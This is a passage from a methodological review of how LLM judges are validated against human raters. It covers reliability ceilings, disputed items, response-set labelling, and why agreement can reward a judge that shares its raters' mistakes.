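For *R*₁ = 0.50, the two formulas together give these values:

| Raters in the panel | Reliability of their mean | Correlation of one more rater with the mean | Correlation of a perfect judge with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

A judge that correlates at 0.70 with the mean of five raters therefore does better than a typical rater would but is still well short of the limit. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both benchmarks, one for a typical rater compared with the others and one for an ideal model.

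Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derive the same limit for tests in which people rate the quality of audio or video. They imagine an oracle that knows each file's true quality *Y*. The average of *n* votes varies across files as much as *Y* does, plus the average variance of the votes on a single file, *v*, divided by *n*. The oracle's correlation with the average vote is therefore

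*ρ* = √(Var(*Y*)/(Var(*Y*) + *v*/*n*))

and no real estimator can be expected to do better. The derivation allows some raters to be harsh and others lenient, as long as these biases cancel out. It does require the average vote to approach the true quality as the number of votes grows. Pieper and Voran call this assumption the bedrock of subjective testing, and it is reasonable for sound quality, which is largely a matter of how a recording sounds to people. If most raters overlook the same gap in a proof, though, more votes bring the average closer to the wrong score.

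Items often have different numbers of ratings, and raters disagree more on some items than on others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling under these conditions. The method takes the variance of the items' average ratings and subtracts the part due to noise, which is each item's rating variance divided by its number of ratings, averaged over items. It then divides the remainder by the original variance and takes the square root. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

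The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels, so the estimate can be tested. Cumlin split the raters of four datasets into halves and calculated the ceiling from only one half. For speech clips in the BVCC dataset, the squared ceiling was 0.798 and the actual correlation between halves was 0.801. For film ratings the figures were 0.734 and 0.728, and for the emotional intensity of music 0.499 and 0.502. The fit was worst for SOMOS, another speech dataset, at 0.258 and 0.297. A perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.5 with either half of the SOMOS panel, which is higher than the correlation between the halves themselves.

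Cumlin then used the ceiling to diagnose DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people will rate speech quality. On a whole dataset, the model's correlation with raters was 0.87 and the ceiling was 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, its correlation was only 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. If the model had reached the same fraction of the ceiling on those clips as on the whole dataset, it would have scored 0.64, so roughly half of the drop comes from the lower ceiling and half from the model.

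Cumlin defines the perfect predictor as one that gives the raters' expected average score. The ceiling therefore limits how well a judge can predict the panel's scores. A judge that always gave the correct scores would reach it only if the panel's errors cancelled out.

### Sorting items by how much the raters disagree

Even with a sound ceiling, one overall figure may not show where a judge does well. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped items by how much the raters agreed, then compared humans and judges within each group. One of their datasets, MNLI, has five human labels per item for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and its label was its most frequent answer over 20 runs. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

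| Items | Share of items | Raters with each other | Judge with the raters' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five labels match | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five match | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer match | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge is well behind the humans on the clear items and far ahead on the disputed ones, so overall it seems to match them. Elangovan and colleagues found similar patterns in ratings of summaries and in the MT-Bench votes, and concluded that the apparent match is largely due to noisy labels. They argue that a judge that gave the majority's view would do as well as the humans on the unanimous items.

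They also showed that a judge that labels at random can look better than people on disputed items. When two raters choose different labels from two options, their agreement is zero. The judge's label, even if chosen by coin toss, must match one of theirs, so its average agreement with the two raters is 50%.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) may show a similar effect. It replicated 14 annotation studies and split them by human reliability. In the seven more reliable studies, humans had an average alpha of 0.61 with each other, and all models but the oldest had between 0.47 and 0.64 with humans. In the seven less reliable studies, the human average fell to 0.28, and the same models had between 0.29 and 0.44. The paper concludes that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but the group chosen for low human agreement is the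 only one where all of these models exceeded the human average.

Sorting also creates a bias on the clear items. Elangovan and colleagues selected the unanimous items by the raters' own agreement, which guarantees the raters an alpha of 1.00, so any imperfect judge scores lower. A fairer test would measure how well another human, who had no part in the selection, does on the same items.

### Putting a human in the judge's place

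*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to three software engineering benchmarks, using the judge that the original study had found best for each one.

- **Code summaries:** 1,163 descriptions of Java or Python code, each with three ratings for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- **Commit messages:** 400 notes that programmers attached to changes in their code. Six raters scored how well each note explained what had changed and why. The judge was GPT-4.
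- **Readability:** 124 pieces of Java code, which nine computer science students rated. The judge was Mistral Large.

The usual comparison is between the judge's alpha with the panel's median and the alpha among individual raters. He et al. call this the raw comparison, and it has the mismatch described above because the median is less noisy than any one rater. Their matched comparison leaves out each rater in turn and scores that rater against the median of the others. They also made a pairwise comparison, which drops the median and treats the judge as one more rater.

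| Criterion | Raters with each other | Left-out rater with the others' median | Judge with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit message, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
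| Commit message, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The judge beats the humans on the "why" of commit messages and on readability in the raw comparison, but it trails them on all nine criteria in the matched comparison. The readability gap in the matched comparison is not statistically significant.

He and colleagues then divided the items into high, partial and low consensus. Between 3% and 50% of items had low consensus, depending on the criterion. For the "why" of commit messages, GPT-4's alpha with the median in this group was 0.63, against 0.40 among the raters. But a rater left out of the median reached 0.57, and GPT-4's lead of 0.06 was not significant. In another control, three of the six raters decided which messages counted as disputed and the other three supplied the scores. This reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03. The pairwise comparison still gave it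 a small but significant lead of 0.07, so the advantage may not be entirely an artefact.

On disputed ratings of content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo still led by a significant 0.43 in both Java and Python after the baseline was matched. He et al. therefore tested a human as the judge. They held out one of the three raters, called a summary disputed if the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as they had scored the model. The human led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries against the same two raters. Choosing items on which particular raters disagree makes those raters compare poorly with anyone else, so the model's lead is not evidence of superhuman judging.

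The same bias appears in reverse on the clear items. Selecting clear commit messages by the ratings of all six raters guarantees an alpha of 1.00. When He and colleagues used only the other five raters to select them, the left-out rater's alpha with their median was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still scored significantly lower. This supports the claim by Elangovan and colleagues that judges fall short on clear items, but also means that their table overstates the gap.

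Newer judges did not do consistently better. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several AI agents. Each agreed with the panel's median more closely than the original judge did on at most four of the nine criteria. On Java conciseness, GPT-5.5's alpha was −0.01. GPT-5.5 may judge conciseness poorly, or it may apply a stricter standard than the raters did. The two multi-agent systems reached 0.52 and 0.46 on readability, above the left-out student's 0.40, but the differences were not significant in the main analysis.

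These comparisons, like the alternative annotator test, all measure how closely a judge matches the panel, so a judge's agreement score falls when it flags an error that most raters missed. This matters little for criteria such as fluency, and He and colleagues doubt that such criteria have a single correct rating. It matters more for content adequacy, because a summary can be plainly wrong about what the code does.

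For studies that need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA. For each item, *C* is the average distance between the raters' scores and *D* is the average distance between the judge's score and theirs. *D*₀ is the distance expected from a scorer who ignores the item and draws scores at random, with the frequencies that the raters used overall. The item's weight is *w* = *D*₀ − *C*, or 0 if that is negative, and

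HCA = Σ*w*(*D*₀ − *D*)/Σ*w*(*D*₀ − *C*)

A random scorer has an HCA of about 0, and an HCA of 1 means that the judge is as close to the raters as they are to each other. In an example from the paper, three raters score one item 5, 5, 5 and another 4, 4, 3. If random scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, these items get weights of 2 and 0.67. A third item with scores of 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight, because the raters are further apart than random scores would be. A judge that gives each of the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60.

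This weighting removes much of the noise that makes judges look good on disputed items. But if the raters are less competent than the model, it also gives the most weight to any mistakes they all make, and little or none to hard items on which they disagree. He and colleagues state that a score above 1 shows closeness to the raters and doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

### Translation metrics that outrank people

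Machine translation researchers have long tested automatic metrics against human ratings. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) added human evaluators to the rankings of these metrics. They used test sets from 2020 and from 2022 to 2024 in which several groups of people had rated the same translations. One set of expert annotations, made under a detailed protocol called MQM, served as the reference, and the metrics and the other human evaluations were ranked by how well they matched it. They kept only passages for which no rater contributed to more than one evaluation, since a person's agreement with themselves would have raised the human scores.

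Human evaluations usually scored highest on the test sets from 2020, but not on later ones. On the English–German set from 2023, an automatic metric called GEMBA-MQM scored 94.5% on ranking translation systems in the same order as the reference. Two human evaluations under the same protocol were statistically tied with it, at 93.5% and 93.2%, while a third scored 88.9% and fell in a lower statistical group. At ranking different translations of the same passage, the best metric scored 62.5% and the best human evaluation 58.4%. On the English–Spanish set from 2024, two metrics ranked systems significantly better than the one human evaluation, scoring about 86% against 80%.

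Proietti and colleagues nevertheless consider it premature to claim human parity. The measure for single passages may favour metrics, because they give finely graded scores while people give whole numbers or choose from a few categories. Some of the human ratings may be poor. On the 2023 English–German set, most human evaluations were in the same statistical group as BLEU, the old word-matching metric, although that set had only 145 passages. The test passages may also have been too easy, making the systems' translations hard to tell apart. A metric that assesses only fluency matched one human evaluation at ranking systems, which suggests that the translations differed mainly in small points of style.

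They also point out that a metric can outrank a human evaluator either by judging translations better or by fitting the habits of the particular people who made the reference, and that these benchmarks cannot show which. They cite a metric whose developers reached exceptionally high agreement by optimising it to match the raters. They suggest harder test sets, better annotation and several ratings per translation, among other remedies. Collecting several ratings would raise the correlation ceiling, but it would not correct mistakes the raters share.

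### One judge and two panels

A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend heavily on who the human raters are. In SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, three experts and five crowd workers rated the same summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, score all the summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. Across the four qualities, the mean correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers.

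Random noise in the crowd's ratings cannot explain this. For coherence, a single crowd worker's reliability was 0.49. The attenuation and Spearman–Brown formulas predict that such a worker's ratings should correlate at 0.63 with the average of the other four, which matches what Narayanan found. The crowd's average had a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79, so a judge's correlation with that average could reach 0.91. Someone who had only the crowd's ratings would have found them reliable and blamed the judge for any disagreement.

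But the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. A stronger judge didn't help either. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times as large, the mean correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

Narayanan then looked at what the scores depended on in SummEval, which contains summaries of the same 100 articles by 16 systems. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings. The crowd workers apparently responded consistently to something about the articles, so their ratings were of little use for deciding which system writes better summaries.

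This does not prove the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second, while the crowd workers had one anonymous round. Seeing those scores may have made the experts' ratings more reliable without making them more accurate. Narayanan leaves the cause of the difference open, and the study covers only one dataset and one family of judges. Few datasets allow the same check, because it requires separate ratings of the same items from two identifiable groups.

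## Telling a weak rater from an ambiguous question

When two careful raters give the same output different verdicts, one may have made an error, or the item may be indeterminate, meaning that more than one verdict is correct under the rating instructions. Better raters, more time or a second look can help fix errors, but an indeterminate item has no single correct label to find. For indeterminate items, researchers can rewrite the instructions until only one verdict is correct, or record every correct verdict and accept any of them from the judge. The agreement rate does not show which remedy is needed, because an evenly split panel has the same agreement rate whatever the reason.

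Suppose raters are instructed to judge whether a proof is valid, and half of them accept it even though it divides by a quantity that can be zero. The proof is invalid, so those raters are wrong.

Whether an item is indeterminate depends on the instructions as well as the output. Suppose half of the raters find a joke offensive. If they are asked whether the joke offends them, nobody is wrong. If they are asked whether it would offend most adults in the country, there is one correct answer, and a rater can get it wrong.

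Specialists may disagree about a treatment plan both because one of them made an error and because the question is ambiguous. One may have missed that the proposed drug interacts with another the patient takes. Two others may have noticed everything and still differ over how much risk of relapse to accept to avoid a side effect. If the instructions ask only whether the plan is appropriate, the verdicts of these two can both be correct.

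### Signs that separate error from ambiguity

Researchers often cannot tell from the verdicts alone why raters disagree. They can, however, change the raters' expertise, time or information, or show a rater the opposing verdict, and see what happens. In the three cases, they should expect roughly this:

| | More expertise | More time or information | Seeing the other verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof | Raters converge on "invalid" | Raters who check every line converge | Those who accepted the proof give way once they see the faulty step |
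| Offensive joke | The split remains | The split remains | Raters understand the other reaction and keep their own |
| Treatment plan | The split narrows | The split narrows if a relevant fact was missing | Some raters withdraw their verdict, others call both defensible |

In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), agreement rose with expertise. Raters marked how far GPT-5.6's replies to distressed or advice-seeking Reddit posts soothed the poster, reframed the situation, or endorsed the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame. Lay raters agreed at 0.27 for soothing, 0.26 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing. Two clinically trained raters reached 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on a nearly equivalent coefficient. This suggests that much of the lay disagreement was error. But there were only two trained raters, both from the same university's counselling programme,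 and they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same conventions.

Specialists can disagree even when each has a coherent approach to rating. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as a minimum, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some rated consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists justified their ratings with coherent but incompatible approaches, which put safety, the user's engagement or the user's culture first. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is not measurement error and that averaging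 such ratings yields only an arithmetic compromise. For example, if one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 and another gives it 5, the average of 3 represents neither view.

The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists were not careless, but a coherent approach can still be mistaken. If replies written in one style led to more suicides, a psychiatrist who rated them as safe would be wrong, even if the rating fit their philosophy. The study had no outcome data to check the ratings against.

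The role of missing information is clearer in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, physicians judge whether a model's reply meets a written criterion. They split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, so unusually harsh or lenient raters caused little of the disagreement. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high as where there was no uncertainty. Where only the medicine was uncertain, the odds were practically unchanged, at 1.01 times. Perhaps physicians who don't know the answer to a medical question can still agree that a good reply admits the uncertainty.

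Borgohain and Mariathas infer that filling in the missing context could reduce disagreement. That is plausible, but they did not test it by supplying the missing facts and asking the physicians again. Missing context explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) tests whether raters stand by their verdicts. Its raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences using MNLI's three labels ("follows", "contradicts" or "neither") and explained each label. At least a month later, they reviewed their own and each other's explanations. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. On one item, one rater had chosen "follows", two "neither" and one "contradicts". Only the two who had chosen "neither" still accepted their own explanations, so the other two labels counted as errors, even though other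 raters accepted the explanation for "contradicts".

Asking raters to judge the same item again later catches slips, but a rater who lacks the mathematics to see a flaw in a proof will still accept it a month later, and the mistake will pass for legitimate variation. Raters can also change their scores for bad reasons. According to figures that Narayanan cites, the experts who rated summaries for SummEval had an alpha of 0.41 in their first round, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49, and reached 0.71 after seeing each other's scores. They may have noticed things they had missed, or they may have deferred to one another. A rater's reason for switching is more informative than the switch itself, because anyone with enough mathematics can check a reason such as "the divisor in line four can be zero", but not one such as "the others seemed sure".

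### Asking for one label or for every acceptable label

Most validations use forced choice, where raters must pick one label even if two seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a "response set", where raters select every label they consider reasonable. Researchers can reduce either kind of rating to a single result or keep the proportions, which gives four possible references for validating a judge.

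| Raters select | Single result | Proportions |
|---|---|---|
| One label | The most common label | Share of raters who chose each label |
| All reasonable labels | A set of acceptable labels | Share of raters who included each label |

In the bottom right cell, the shares can add up to more than 100%, because a rater may include both "toxic" and "not toxic".

Forced choice loses information that no later calculation can recover from the votes alone. Suppose a share *p* of raters call a comment toxic, and let *β* be the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The share who find "toxic" reasonable is then

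*p* + *β*(1 − *p*)

Suppose 30% of raters choose "toxic" for a comment in a forced-choice vote. The share who could reasonably call it toxic is 30% if *β* is 0 and 51% if *β* is 0.3. A filter that removes comments that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic should keep this comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced-choice votes are identical.

Forced choice can also favor the wrong judge. For example, raters might consider 40 of 100 comments clearly harmless, 20 clearly toxic and 40 open to either label, and label the open ones "not toxic" when forced to choose. Judge A sorts the comments into the same three groups but labels the open ones "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B considers the open ones harmless and misses half of the clearly toxic ones. With forced choice, A agrees with the raters on 60 comments and B on 90, so B looks much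 better. But the filter should remove the 60 comments for which "toxic" is a reasonable label. If both judges list every reasonable label, A removes those 60, while B removes only 10 and makes the right decision on 50 of the 100 comments.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested eight models. On SummEval's fluency ratings, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best judge by one forced-choice measure, but using it instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

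These figures depend partly on simulation. The human labels in the datasets were all forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume values of *β* for the raters. They varied *β* over the range they had measured in the judges, which was 0.1 to 0.53 for fluency. If people accept second labels less often than models do, the loss from forced choice will usually be smaller.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the ambiguity where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and defining when to use it. Otherwise, they recommend collecting response sets. Researchers who already have forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings on a small subset and use these to estimate *β*. In their experiments, 100 such ratings worked almost as well as full response sets.

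More specific questions help, though perhaps not by much. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), pairs of business experts graded long answers to 413 management problems. Agreement between their rankings (Kendall's *τ*) was 0.34 when they ranked by preference and 0.43 when the rankings came from a checklist written for each problem.

Response sets do not solve the problem of weak raters. Guerdan and colleagues treat error as a departure from the labels a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully, and assume all raters make errors equally often. That leaves out raters who would accept a flawed proof however carefully they read it. A rater who cannot follow the proof might also select both "valid" and "invalid", which makes the proof look indeterminate when the rater is just unsure. The form should therefore offer "I can't tell" separately from "both are correct".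 *VariErr NLI* let its raters answer "I don't know" when they reviewed explanations, but such an option only helps if raters recognize when they can't judge an answer.

### Judges compared with experts and non-experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), an early study of judges in specialist fields, compared them only with experts. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers to 25 instructions in their own field. They agreed with the judges' overall preferences 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health; chance agreement would be 50%. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that experts should remain part of the evaluation, which was sensible advice for the judges of 2024. But the percentages alone don't show how many disagreements were the judges' mistakes and how many involved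 two equally good answers.

Chi and colleagues compared two newer judges with both trained and lay raters. The table gives weighted kappas.

| Compared with | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained raters' average** | | | |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| **Lay raters' average** | | | |
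| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Someone who validated these judges only against lay raters might have rejected them. But the lay majority found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked, and most of these misses are probably errors, because the lay raters had a version of the same rubric. On endorsement, the judges' agreement scores of 0.63 and 0.65 are higher than the trained raters' 0.40 with each other, but Chi and colleagues caution against concluding that the judges outperformed the raters, because the judges were compared with an average.

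The same lay raters found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style replies, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The judges found more endorsement in the friend-style replies. The helpfulness ratings can still be right, because they record how the replies came across to the raters. The same panel can therefore be a good reference for one question about a set of replies and a poor one for another.

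SummEval shows a similar gap between experts and crowd workers, and not only for the Qwen2.5 judges that Narayanan used. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as judges. On coherence, consistency and relevance, their agreement with the experts exceeded their agreement with the crowd by 0.41 to 0.97. On consistency, Gemma 3 had an alpha of 0.65 with the experts, while the crowd had an alpha of −0.35 with them. On fluency, however, both judges and the crowd had negative agreement with the experts.

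### If the judge may be stronger than its raters

A judge can look ordinary or superhuman depending on how researchers interpret disagreement. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI compared pairs of AI-generated research reports. There were ten pairs, and five people judged each one. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

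If one report in each pair is better, the experts are equally accurate and all errors are independent, the agreement formula for two labels implies that the experts are right 70% of the time and the judge 95% of the time. But if the reports in each pair are good in different ways and the instructions don't specify which qualities matter more, either choice may be correct, and the judge merely shares the more popular preference. With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge's lead over the experts is uncertain.

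When researchers mistake rater error for legitimate disagreement, they overlook differences in the raters' competence. If they accept both verdicts on the flawed proof because the raters split evenly, a judge that finds the flaw scores no better than one that misses it, and the researchers don't learn that half of the raters missed it too.

Treating differences of opinion as errors creates a false gap in ability between raters and the judge. If 55% of raters say a joke doesn't offend them and researchers make that the correct answer, the other 45% appear incompetent. A judge that has learned to predict the majority then appears better than most raters, even though it has no more information about the joke than they do.

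*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation company Forum AI, separates unclear standards from what it calls "reasonable pluralism". When disagreement over a standard persists, the company revises the standard. When reasonable experts differ at a deeper level, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The vote produces a single label, so the judge is marked down for giving a minority verdict that the company's own experts consider reasonable. Recording both verdicts would avoid this.

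When a judge may be stronger than its raters, it is therefore worth asking both sides for their reasons before scoring a disputed item. If one side points to a fault that others can confirm, the item has a correct label, even if most raters missed the fault. If both sides have the facts right and differ only over priorities that the instructions leave open, both verdicts should count. Sometimes nobody available can check the reasons, and researchers should report those items separately instead of settling them by vote. This procedure cannot detect a mistake that the judge and all the raters share, since nobody disputes the item.

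## Why agreement and accuracy part when the judge is better than the raters

A mistake that a judge shares with its raters lowers the judge's accuracy but raises its agreement with them. Agreement is therefore a safe way to choose a judge only if the judge and raters share few mistakes.

When judges' errors are independent of the raters' errors, the more accurate judge still agrees with the raters more often, even if it is far better than they are. In the earlier example, raters marked 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect and got 200 wrong. A judge that is right on 82% of those answers agrees with the raters on 69%, and one that is right on 95% agrees on 77%. Both agreement rates understate the judges' accuracy, but they rank the judges correctly. The ranking stays correct for any raters who are right more than half the time on a question with two possible answers.

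### Two judges and 200 wrong labels

Judge A is right on 95% of the answers and errs independently of the raters, so only about 10 of its 50 mistakes fall among the 200 answers the raters mislabelled. Judge B is right on only 82% of the answers, and 150 of its 180 mistakes fall among those 200.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right, raters right | 760 | 770 |
| Judge right, raters wrong | 190 | 50 |
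| Judge wrong, raters right | 40 | 30 |
| Judge wrong, raters wrong | 10 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 82% |
| Agreement with the raters | 77% | 92% |

Anyone who chooses the judge with the higher agreement will choose B, which makes more than three times as many mistakes as A. Checking more answers would only make this wrong choice look more certain. On a sample of 200, A would match about 154 labels and B about 184, and that gap is already too wide to be luck.

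With two possible labels, the general relation is

agreement = 1 − *r* − *e* + 2*s*

where *r* is the share of items that the raters get wrong, *e* is the share that the judge gets wrong and *s* is the share that both get wrong. For B, this is 1 − 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.92. A mistake that the judge makes alone costs it one match, while a mistake that it shares with the raters gains it one.

The overlap can therefore matter more than the judge's accuracy. The table gives the possible range of agreement with raters who are right 80% of the time.

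| Judge's accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement with independent errors | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 62% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 74% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Once a judge is more accurate than its raters, the highest agreement it can reach falls as its accuracy rises. Judge A could not reach B's 92% agreement even if the raters had also made all 50 of its mistakes. In this example, any agreement above 80% proves that the judge repeats some of the raters' mistakes, and B's 92% means that it repeats at least 120. But a developer can't draw that conclusion without knowing that the raters are right only 80% of the time.

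Even that knowledge is not enough to recover the judge's accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a judge's measured error rates for known human error, provided that the judge and the humans err independently. If error rates are the same on good and bad answers, the corrected accuracy in this example is (agreement − 0.2)/0.6. This formula correctly gives 95% for A. For B it gives 120%, which is impossible and so shows that the errors are not independent. But a judge that is wrong on 100 of the raters' 200 mistakes and on 130 other answers agrees with the raters 77% of the time, like A. The formula would also give 95% for this judge, although its true accuracy is 77%.

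### How often errors overlap

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of overlap called error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each labeller was right or wrong. It compares the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong with the share that independent errors would produce. Judge A's error consistency with the raters is 0, and judge B's is (0.92 − 0.692)/(1 − 0.692) = 0.74. Calculating it requires the correct verdicts, so it can only be used on questions with known answers. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that two labellers with very different accuracies can never score high on it. Judge A's maximum is 0.35, so a low score for a strong judge is weak evidence that its errors are independent.

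Machines do not always make mistakes on the same items as people. Geirhos and colleagues had people and image-recognition networks sort the same pictures into 16 categories. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the overlap between the networks' errors and people's was close to chance. The networks' errors overlapped much more with each other's.

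Language models also share many errors with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Matches were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even from different companies. This is another reason to discount agreement between two automated judges.

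Evidence on overlap between language models and people is harder to interpret, because the reference labels come from people too. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 judges with human labels on three datasets. All 32 contradicted the human label on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in the third. Independent errors would produce far fewer than one such item. The judges may all have made the same mistake, or the human label may be wrong. According to the paper, differences in item difficulty can also produce such clusters. A judge and its raters may likewise both misjudge the same convoluted proofs without either having learned from the other.

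### Tuning a judge to match its raters

Developers can also create the overlap themselves. *PromptOps* (2026), which describes a method for improving judges' prompts, calls agreement with the intended evaluation policy a central measure of quality and notes that developers usually measure it with human labels. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 texts for faithfulness to the input data and revised a judge's prompt until its verdicts followed their labels more closely. They then compared five judges on agreement and picked one. They also checked the judges on 108 texts not used for tuning. Such a check can catch a prompt that fits only the quirks of the first sample, but not a mistake that the annotators make in both samples.

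Suppose a developer tries to raise judge A's agreement with the raters. A differs from the raters on 230 answers. A is wrong on 40 of these, and the raters are wrong on the other 190. The developer takes the raters' labels as correct and so counts all 230 as errors by A, but changing A's judgment to match the raters' would introduce an error in more than four out of five cases.

Whether tuning makes those changes depends on the kind of mistakes the raters make. If their mistakes are random, they average out, as in the simulations by Richie and colleagues, and tuning will mostly correct A's own errors. But if the raters tend to pass confident answers with a subtle flaw, a judge can match them by passing such answers too, which moves it towards B. Evidence on how systematic raters' errors are belongs to the study of the raters themselves.

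A model trained on imperfect labels can therefore be better than the labellers. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Goldberg in which a model that mimicked experts' predictions outperformed the experts. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) lists several newer cases in which a student model outperformed the teacher that labelled its training data.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measured how much strong language models copy the mistakes of weaker ones. The researchers trained strong models on weak models' labels for language tasks, chess puzzles and predictions of which chatbot answer people would prefer. In many cases, the strong model agreed with the weak one noticeably more often than the weak one was right. A strong model that never repeated the weak one's mistakes would agree with it only when it was right, so the strong models must have copied some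 mistakes. Strong models prompted with five examples labeled by a weak model also did worse than those prompted with five correctly labeled examples.

In the same experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Copying also fell when the researchers added a training term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, including those that contradicted the supervisor. In a few cases, the student then agreed more with the correct labels than with the labels it had trained on.

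However, human raters may be a worse case than weaker models. According to the paper, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas the strong models it tested had no special training in imitating weaker ones. A judge trained on enormous amounts of human writing may be able to reproduce its raters' misconceptions easily.

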